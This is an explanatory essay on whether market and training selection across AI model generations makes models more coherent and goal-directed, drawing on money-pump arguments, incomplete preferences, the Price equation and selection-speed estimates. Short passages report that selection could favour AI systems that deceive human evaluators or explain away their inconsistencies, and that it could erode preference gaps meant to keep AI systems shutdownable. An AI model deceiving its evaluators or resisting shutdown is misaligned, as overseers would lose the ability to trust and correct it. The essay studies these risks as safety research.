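# Whether selection across successive generations of AI models produces coherent, goal-directed systems

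## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build large AI models train a model, test it, sell access to it, and some months later replace it with a successor that reuses much of the data, code and training methods that worked last time. Models that do badly contribute little to later ones. AI safety researchers have long argued about whether capable AI systems will tend to have consistent preferences and lasting goals. Much of that argument concerns what an inconsistent agent could lose to someone who set out to exploit it. A separate question is whether replacing models this way tends to make them more consistent, and perhaps more goal-directed, even if nobody ever exploits an inconsistency in any of them.

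### Two coding assistants

Imagine two companies that sell coding assistants, Alder and Birch. On any single step, such as writing one function or fixing one bug, the two succeed equally often. Birch, however, sometimes undoes its own decisions. While adding a booking page to a website it picks a library for handling dates, writes several files around it, swaps the library for another and then swaps it back, though it has learned nothing new about either library in the meantime. (Had a test failed, the swap would have been good sense. Consistency doesn't mean ignoring evidence.)

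Suppose a typical task takes twenty steps at 50 cents each, and Birch reverses itself four times per task, adding two steps each time. Alder's customer pays $10 and Birch's pays $14 for equally good code, although nobody has tricked Birch. Some customers compare bills and leave Birch, so its maker builds the next model, Birch 2, using as much of Alder's method as it can find out. Birch 2 reverses itself once per task and Alder never does, so the average across the two products on the market has fallen from 2 reversals per task to 0.5.

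Three different claims sit inside this story, and people often run them together.

One idea is that an inconsistent agent can be exploited. If a vendor collected a fee each time Birch changed libraries, it could keep Birch switching and go on collecting, though the story includes no such vendor. Decision theorists call this scheme a money pump and have long based arguments on it.

Another is that an inconsistent agent wastes resources even without an adversary. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of two people who take turns driving toward different places and so cover less ground in any direction than either would alone. Her other example is a company that cycles through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the core business the next. Birch's extra $4 is this kind of waste.

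The remaining claim is that competition will make a population more consistent. This claim is about Birch's successors, since Birch itself never improves. It can be false even if the claim about waste is true. Customers may care more about Birch's better customer service than about four dollars. Some may like an assistant that seems to reconsider. Birch's maker may misread why Alder succeeded and copy its friendly tone.

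Grace lists three routes by which the advantages of coherence could change an agent: the agent reforms itself, the people or selection procedures that produce it favour coherence, or coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent that reforms itself would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make the inconsistency a priority, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Birch meets none of these conditions, but its successor changed anyway because other parties read the bills.

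### Preferences, coherence and goals

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard it as a judgement that explains choices, while a minority identify it with the disposition to choose. The difference matters for AI models because an experimenter usually sees only the choices. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, logicians tend to start from "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other.

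An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This agent has no best fruit, and it will pay a little for each trade even though three trades return it to the fruit it started with.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An assistant might have no ranking between a faster web page and one that blind users can navigate more easily. This gap differs from indifference. If someone slightly improved one of the pages, an indifferent agent would choose that page, while an agent with a gap might still be unable to rank the two. Many theorists deny that rationality requires completeness, though most want it to be possible to fill the gaps without breaking transitivity.

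Expected utility extends ranking to uncertain outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. Suppose Alder can patch a module, which is certain to save 4 hours, or rewrite it, which has a 70% chance of saving 10 hours and a 30% chance of losing 5. If utility is hours saved, the patch scores 4 and the rewrite scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so an expected utility maximiser chooses the rewrite. An agent counts as an expected utility maximiser if an observer can describe its choices in this way, whether or not the agent does any arithmetic.

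Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together as if they came from one stable ranking of outcomes. Birch 2 is more coherent than Birch. Goal-directedness is the tendency to act so as to bring about certain outcomes across varied situations. Alder is goal-directed to the extent that it still gets the booking page finished when the database is down or a colleague has renamed half the files.

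An agent can be coherent without pursuing any lasting goal. Grace describes a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. It perfectly maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each exact situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. But the creature is not trying to achieve anything by twitching, and it would do nothing to protect its ability to twitch tomorrow.

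The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of construction to argue that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, and as a point of logic he is right. Grace replies that some ways of becoming coherent are more likely than others. For example, an agent might trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. If something makes it more coherent, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue more effectively what it was already pursuing. Grace calls this a guess and says that nobody knows how strong the effect is. Her argument also assumes that the agent starts with something like preferences about outcomes. A rise in coherence is therefore at best indirect evidence of a rise in goal-directedness.

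### How developers make a model generation

A model generation is one round of building, testing and releasing models, whose results shape the next round. It starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later training turns the network into an assistant. The model first imitates good examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and often run several versions of the later training side by side. They test the candidates,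 release one or a few, watch how people use them, and eventually retire them.

Somebody or something keeps some variants and drops others at several points in this process.

| Point | What varies | What decides | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | Attempts at a task | The grader's score and gradient descent | Altered weights in the same model |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies and parallel training runs | Developers, with test results in hand | The weights of the chosen copy |
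| Product launches | Finished candidates | The company's judgement of quality, cost and risk | The released model and the methods behind it |
| Customers' choices | Rival products | Users and the firms that pay | Revenue, usage data, methods that competitors copy |

Training updates are the hardest to place in this table. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent on one model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators over which models to use, ban or copy to evolution. But they also call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Both descriptions seem fair, and which one applies depends on where a change happens. Birch's reversals might disappear during reinforcement learning because a grader marks down long, expensive attempts, in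 which case one model improved before any customer saw it. If they disappear because customers left and the maker copied Alder, the change happened between generations of models.

Customers' choices can also change the mix of assistants in use without any new training. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users of AI assistants who differ in the model they choose and the general direction they give it. Less successful users imitate more successful ones, so some combinations of model and instruction spread even though the models themselves don't change.

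### The conditions for evolution by selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most commonly cited statement of what evolution by selection requires. In the version that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, sets out, there are three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
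- Differential reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed how little this assumes. It requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, so offspring may resemble their parents because of genes or culture. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Competition also does not guarantee selection. Hammond and colleagues point out that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible. If Alder and Birch fought over customers for a year and neither ever had a successor, they would compete without evolving.

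*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies the scheme directly to AI. A model that people receive well contributes more to the next generation, through its data or its architecture. Mutation represents fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) or a change in the mix of data. It is disputed whether real AI development meets Lewontin's conditions closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

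Differences in reproduction alone also don't show that a particular trait caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes variation that causes some individuals to reproduce more from drift, a change in the population that happens by chance. Suppose a lawsuit unrelated to Birch's reversals bankrupts its maker. The models left on the market are then more consistent on average, even though Birch's reversals didn't cause its removal.

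### What would count as evidence

Two questions need separate answers: whether models are becoming more coherent, and whether selection is the reason.

Measuring the trend means giving successive models the same choices and the same long tasks, and allowing for skill. A weak model may contradict itself because it misread the question. The same difficulty affects measurements of goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with it by defining goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they score it as

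(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance).

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model takes noisy measurements of blocks' heights and then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model reaches 16 cm. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement over random choice that its skill allowed, so poor measuring skill does not in itself lower the score. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task.

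A high success rate can also hide behaviour that doesn't serve the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had to cross a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues hold that the field has no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and argue for examining a model's internal representations alongside its behaviour.

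Even a clear upward trend in coherence would not establish its cause. Larger models might be more consistent because they are more skilled. Developers might also have produced the change on purpose. If Birch's engineers read the logs, notice the reversals and write training exercises to remove them, Birch 2 improves without anybody having chosen among variants. Commercial pressure may well have prompted this directed change, but directed change removes only faults that somebody notices and knows how to fix, while selection could in principle remove a fault that nobody has identified, as long as the fault costs money.

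The most telling evidence would come from an experiment on variants that are equally skilled but differ in how often they reverse themselves. In some lines, experimenters would keep the variants with the lowest cost per finished task. In others, they would keep the same number at random. They would build successors the same way in both and repeat the whole experiment several times. If reversals fell in the cost-selected lines but showed no consistent trend in the random ones, selection would be the natural explanation, especially if nobody had scored consistency directly. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to look for less direct signs that consistent models won customers at equal skill and price per step, that they won because of their consistency, and that their successors inherited it.

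Several findings would count against the claim. Consistent variants might finish tasks no more efficiently than inconsistent ones. A model's consistency might not predict its successor's, which would mean the trait is not inherited. Buyers might reward traits that reduce consistency, such as an assistant's readiness to agree with whatever the user said last. And if coherence rose just as fast in models that never faced customers or competitors, market selection would explain little of the rise.

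## What decision theory says about the cost of inconsistency

Selection can make models more consistent only if inconsistency puts them at a disadvantage. The best-known argument that it does concerns exploitation by others. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving AI systems converge on maximising expected utility, a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, developed the argument further. In outline, the argument is that others can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility, and capable agents will not leave themselves open to this, so they will act as expected utility maximisers.

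### Four axioms and a money pump

The argument starts from a theorem that if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, called axioms, then some set of utilities and probabilities describes all its choices as maximising expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives a version whose axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Below, A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ≽ B means that it ranks A at least as high as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

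- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

Independence requires that an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, if the other 70% yields the same thing in both gambles. Continuity requires that an agent give up a middling outcome for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes if the chance of the best is high enough, and keep it if that chance is low enough.

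The theorem does not involve losses. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an AI would have a reason to satisfy them.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The agent starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and $9.00, and will pay one cent for any swap to a topping it prefers.

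| Swap | Slice it now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $9.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $8.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $8.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $8.97 |

After three swaps, the agent has its original slice and three cents less. After 300 rounds it has the same slice and no money, though it wanted every swap. No utility function over toppings fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher utility than mushroom, and mushroom a higher utility than onion. Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated, because keeping the slice and the money would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

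Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that competition pushes agents toward rationality, because competitors in a market, or competing species, have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and profit from them. He says this pressure acts only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that inspects and rewrites itself, he argues, would also remove flaws that no competitor has found yet, if doing so took few resources.

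An example in Omohundro's talk suggests that selection among models would act against inconsistencies even when no one exploits them, contrary to what the talk's claim about markets implies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without any adversary being involved. Like Birch's reversals, these detours would cost money.

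### Whether consistency brings goals with it

Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function applies even to what looks like a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Suppose the swaps happen on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the agent assigns a utility of 1 to having a banana on Monday, a carrot on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday, and 0 to any other fruit on those days. If each penny is worth 0.01, the agent maximises its utility by making all three swaps, which give it 2.97, whereas keeping the apple throughout would give it 1. Grace gives the more familiar example of an airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and a flight home. The airline has not pumped them for money, since they may have wanted to visit Paris and come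 back.

So the statement that an AI will maximise expected utility does not, by itself, rule out any behaviour. Grace replies that coherence can still make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace also argues that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit its behaviour, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than the basic price and cannot attend the classes the upgrade added. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it simply values membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards.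 It therefore has a reason to change, and anyone who pays its bills and can alter it has a reason to do so.

Grace describes three routes to coherence. An agent can reform itself, its makers or a selection procedure can correct it, or more coherent rivals can outcompete it. Only the first requires the agent to notice what it loses through inconsistency, and the other two can work without anyone exploiting the agent.

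Shah, responding to Grace, accepted that the argument makes sense for an agent that already cares about fairly simple outcomes. Shah thought the weak step was the earlier inference from "this system is highly intelligent" to "this system cares about outcomes", which no theorem of rationality justifies. Their final positions were similar. Grace distinguishes having goals weakly, so that outcomes sometimes affect decisions, from having them strongly, so that the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Pressure for coherence could turn weak goals into strong ones, but it probably has no effect on a system without goals.

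Both leave open how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long. The pressure might be substantial for any system with even the faintest goals, or it might matter only for systems that are already close to maximising.

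Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised the harder problem that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace illustrates hidden preferences with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to go to the mountains, the other wants to go to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple's conflict may change what happens next. Ngo objects that researchers cannot identify such a conflict inside an AI, so they fall back on inferring preferences from behaviour, which is open to Shah's objection.

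Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and a hospital might use a similar score to decide whom to treat first, but the score wouldn't help a surgeon design an artificial liver. Similarly, utility may be good enough for comparing how much two assistants waste and still be a poor guide to what either is trying to do. A measured fall in waste would therefore be limited evidence about an assistant's goals.

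### What immunity to exploitation is worth

Bales breaks the exploitation argument into premises and rejects each in its strong form, starting with the premise that every axiom has a money pump to support it. Philosophers have constructed money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity Bales finds only an argument that falls short of one, in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson describes an agent that will accept no risk of some terrible outcome. The agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, the same again for 0.1%, and so on without end. Each payment buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though its behavior may look foolish. Bales thinks a capable AI might well behave like this, for instance if its designers had made it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as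 infinitely bad.

The next premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales grants that there is pressure in this direction. People put a great deal of work into making systems competent, AI helps them do it, and developers keep, deploy and improve the most capable systems while the others fall by the wayside. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this should make systems less exploitable. How far the process goes depends on what immunity is worth and what it costs, and Bales argues that it is worth less than it seems. (Company boards vote inconsistently and survive in ruthless markets, which is one reason for the doubt.)

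An AI's inconsistent preferences are likely to lead to a loss only if other parties know about the inconsistency, want to exploit it and are able to. For example, someone with none of a rare mineral to trade cannot exploit an AI's cyclic preferences about it. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an AI from fraud, threats or a trader who knows the stock market better than it does, so an adversary who cannot run a money pump can often try something else.

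Immunity also takes development effort that could go into making the system better at, say, financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. A coarser description makes the calculation feasible but ignores some of that detail, and approximate methods may do nearly as well. Yudkowsky makes a similar concession about the computation required, but adds that if a circle is too hard for a powerful AI to detect, humans will not detect it either, and the AI will look coherent to them.

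Bales's last cost arises when an AI builds its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it must drop or reverse one of these. Suppose it reverses the third, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, and its maker, which prefers C, will regard that as paying to make things worse. If the AI cares about outcomes no matter who brings them about, it has some reason to pass on its inconsistency.

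Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. That judgement seems reasonable but is hard to check, since nobody has quantified either. The argument still supports the weaker claim that the need to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they are likely to meet and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Because developers reduce exploitability mostly during training, the approximation should be best in situations that resemble training. Even then, predicting what a system will do requires knowing something about its utility function, for the reason Shah gave.

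Bales mentions in a footnote that an agent can also lose without any exploiter, when ordinary events happen to lead it through a bad sequence of choices. Bales sets this case aside because it would justify only limited immunity. But limited immunity is all that selection could be expected to produce, since developers and customers can compare models only on the situations that come up.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

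Completeness needs a separate test, because an agent that cannot rank two options does not necessarily have cyclic preferences. Suppose the assistant prefers a web page that loads in one second to the same page loading in two, but cannot rank either version against a more accessible page. It might swap the one-second page for the accessible page, and later swap the accessible page for the two-second page. Its preferences permit both swaps, but it ends up with a page it likes less than the one it started with. Unlike the pizza buyer, it could have refused either swap without going against any preference.

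The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues, in an exchange about *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), that an agent can avoid this danger with a simple policy of never settling on an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The assistant can still switch from the one-second page to the accessible page, but it will not then accept the two-second page. It avoids the loss and still has no ranking between speed and accessibility. Thornley hopes to use such gaps in ranking to design AI systems that let people switch them off. If selection tended to fill these gaps, it could undo that design.

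*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may pick any plan it finds acceptable, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and has no preference cycles never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

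An agent might gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, as each arbitrary choice restricts the next. Petersen argues against this with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, both equally far away. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule is only carrying out an arbitrary choice and has not come to prefer hay. The harder case is an agent that meets options it had never conceived of. Some filling can occur in this case, but Petersen proves that it has a fixed upper limit however many choices the agent faces.

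Wentworth and Lorell think gaps in preferences are nonetheless wasteful. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and accept a swap only if neither objects. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others, so they refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

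Suppose there is a 20% chance that John and David's last offer will be anchovy while they hold mushroom, and a 40% chance that it will be pepperoni while they hold anchovy. Beforehand, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over anchovy, and David gives up his veto over pepperoni if a coin toss lands heads. The contract lowers the chance of ending with mushroom by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of ending with pepperoni by the same amount, leaving the chance of anchovy unchanged. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both expect to do better. If the coin lands heads, the pair have a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a single agent with gaps like these in its preferences has the same incentive to commit to more complete ones.

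Thornley replies that the pair lose out only because they judge each swap in isolation. An agent that sees it can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni will take that route without any contract. If it cannot see the route, it does not know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objects that real agents often plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answers that such agents can treat a swap as a gamble on later offers and apply the same policy to gambles.

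That defence works for an agent deciding whether to reform itself. But Wentworth and Lorell also consider short-sighted agents whose preferences were set in advance by something else, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent. Thornley concedes that a far-sighted designer might complete such an agent's preferences, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid. Selection across model generations could have the same effect even if a model has no information about what it missed, as long as its developers or customers do. A commenter in the same exchange extends the point to cyclic preferences. A short-sighted agent with such preferences gets what it wants at every swap and may never object to its losses, so the reason to expect advanced agents not to have cyclic preferences is that something outside them has penalised those losses.

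Even an outside optimiser does not always gain by filling a gap. Thornley considers a short-sighted agent that has no preference between A and B and must take one. Half the time, taking B would have led to a later offer of A+, which is better than A. The other half, taking A would have led to B+, which is better than B. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of ending up with something worse than it could have had is

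0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Giving it a firm preference for A or B achieves nothing. If the two cases have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a firm preference for B brings the chance down to 40%. Teaching the agent to plan ahead could bring it down to zero and leave the gap where it was. So selection against this kind of waste might produce better planning and no fuller set of preferences.

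### Losses that need no adversary

Yudkowsky gives two further examples in which nobody tries to exploit anyone. In one, a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves an expected 100. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two for lack of money, he gives up 103 lives to save one. His mistake is putting very different prices on a life within one budget.

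In the other example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She could have made each trade with a different person, none of whom knew about the others.

How much such a flaw costs depends on how often ordinary work sets it off:

average cost per task = chance that a task triggers the flaw × loss when it does

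An inconsistency that loses $1,000 but comes up by accident once in 10 million tasks costs a hundredth of a cent per task on average, which no customer would notice. But someone who discovered it could exploit it every day. If no one is exploiting the system, only inconsistencies that arise in routine work cost enough to matter, and some kinds arise there much more readily than others.

| Inconsistency | Loss with no adversary present |
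|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | Yes, if events keep offering the next option and switching has a cost |
| Different prices for the same thing | Yes, when the choices draw on one budget |
| Violations of independence | Only if events happen to present a losing sequence |
| Gaps in preferences | Only if the agent fails to plan ahead or to take account of what it turned down |
| Refusing any risk of some outcome, however small | No guaranteed loss |
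| Unusual but consistent preferences | None by the agent's own standards |

Whether a model survives depends on people's standards, not its own. Grace imagines an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday the AI buys one for $15. The AI is perfectly coherent, but the user still has a reason to alter or replace it.

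## How selection could change coherence from one generation to the next

Whatever standards buyers and developers apply, the average model can become more consistent in two ways. Consistent models can gain a larger share of use, or successors can be more consistent than the models they replace. The geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that adds these two effects, and biologists use it to work out how much each contributed.

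### The Price equation

Let z be the number of times an assistant reverses itself per task. Let w be its relative fitness, which here means its successors' share of the market in the next generation divided by its own share now. (A product that stays on sale unchanged counts as its own successor.) Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives the equation in this form:

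change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and reversals, measures selection. It is negative if assistants that often reverse themselves tend to lose market share. E(wΔz) is the average change in reversals from each assistant to its successor, weighted by the assistant's fitness. For AI models this is mostly directed change, though it also includes accidents of retraining.

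Suppose Alder never reverses itself, Birch reverses itself four times per task, and each has half the market, so the average weighted by market share is 2. Alder's share then grows to 60%, and Birch's maker replaces Birch with Birch 2, which reverses itself once per task. The shift in market share alone would have lowered the average to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so selection contributed −0.4. Birch 2 has three fewer reversals per task than Birch and 40% of the market, so directed change contributed −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. The new average is 0.4, and three quarters of the reduction came from directed change.

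That split depends on which model counts as the parent. Birch 2 uses Alder's method, so one could call it a descendant of Alder and say that Birch left no descendants. Selection then contributed −2, because every model now on the market descends from Alder, which never reversed itself, and imperfect copying added back 0.4. The total is still −1.6. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that selection caused most of a rise in coherence means little until someone specifies what carries traits from one generation to the next.

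The equation is also only a notational description of change, in Frank's terms. The lawsuit that bankrupts Birch's maker would produce a negative covariance too.

If successors were exact copies, only selection would change average fitness. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, average fitness would then rise in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that AI development is very far from this case. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI that designs its successor may produce something quite unlike itself. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a branching tree in which no design recurs. In this model, AIs design their descendants and people decide how much computing power each AI gets.

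In this model, average fitness need not rise, and can fall towards zero if each generation designs a worse one. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a line of descendants just like itself. So selection for consistency achieves little if retraining tends to destroy it. A slightly less consistent design that survives careless retraining could do better in the long run. Biologists find something similar in organisms, where those on a broad, low fitness peak can outlast those on a narrow, high one.

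### How fast selection works

Suppose a coherent variant has a relative advantage s, so that in each generation its use grows by a factor 1 + s more than its rival's. Its odds, meaning its share divided by its rival's share, then also grow by a factor of 1 + s. Going from 10% of the population to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so the number of generations is

t = ln 81 ÷ ln(1 + s).

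*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, so a number of cycles can be converted into calendar time.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 10% to 90% | Time at three months each | Time at one year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 222 | 55 years | 222 years |
| 20% | 24 | 6 years | 24 years |
| 100% | 6 | 1½ years | 6 years |

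No company has made close to 222 major releases. Customers choosing among finished products can make models noticeably more coherent within a decade only if coherence is worth a great deal to them. Birch's bills are 40% higher than Alder's, which might be a big enough difference, but an inconsistency that adds 2% to the bill probably isn't.

Luck also matters more when there are few generations. Lo and Zhao show that a steady advantage accumulates in proportion to the number of generations, while the effect of chance events grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose outages, price cuts and publicity typically shift the odds between two products by about 30% per generation, in either direction. A 2% advantage would take about 230 generations to match the typical effect of accumulated luck, and a 20% advantage would take about three.

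Training is different because a single run makes many thousands of updates. If each update raised the odds that a model sticks with its first choice of library by just 0.02%, the model would go from doing so 10% of the time to 90% in about 22,000 updates. Frank shows that gradient descent fits the same mathematics as natural selection. When the variants in a population cluster closely around one point, the statistical relation between a trait and fitness becomes a slope, and selection becomes a step up that slope. The resemblance is mathematical, since training changes one model and not a population, but it means that a weak pressure can have a large effect before a model reaches a customer, as long as the grader's score depends on coherence. Prompts can also go through many generations quickly, as in one market experiment with AI agents.

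Selection among fixed variants also cannot introduce a behaviour that no variant has, and a rare variant takes a long time to spread, as Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. At a 20% advantage, a variant that starts at one in a thousand takes 50 generations to reach 90% of the population, compared with 24 for one that starts at one in ten.

They compare this with a process in which each generation also learns and passes on what it learned, closing a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. If Birch's maker closed half the gap each time, four reversals would become two, then one, then a half, even if no rival had shown how to avoid them. In a third process, which adds search, an AI generates several variants of itself, an evaluator identifies the best, and that variant then learns. When learning is effective enough, search with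 learning closes the gap fastest in the long run, and selection alone closes it slowest.

Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves in the right direction. When they give the evaluator a mistaken target, generating more variants only speeds up the move towards the wrong behaviour. Harris similarly finds that if real capability and deceiving human evaluators each add to an AI's reproductive success, selection favours both. An evaluator who rewards answers that sound consistent might likewise get models that are good at explaining away their reversals.

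A large rise in coherence over a few releases would therefore more likely come from training or deliberate redesign than from customers' choices among finished models, though customers may prompt the redesign.

### When selection for success changes coherence

Developers and customers mostly look at whether a model finishes the job, and may never measure its consistency. Coherence can still change, because selection on one trait also shifts any inherited trait that varies with it. Biologists call this a correlated response. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to separate it from selection on the trait itself, and Frank's equation for several traits has the same structure. With two traits, the change in one generation is

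change in coherence = Cov(success, coherence) × b₁ + Var(coherence) × b₂,

where b₁ is the gain in relative fitness from one more point of task success at the same coherence, and b₂ is the gain from one more point of coherence at the same success. The formula gives the change due to selection, and the next generation shows all of it only if successors fully inherit both traits.

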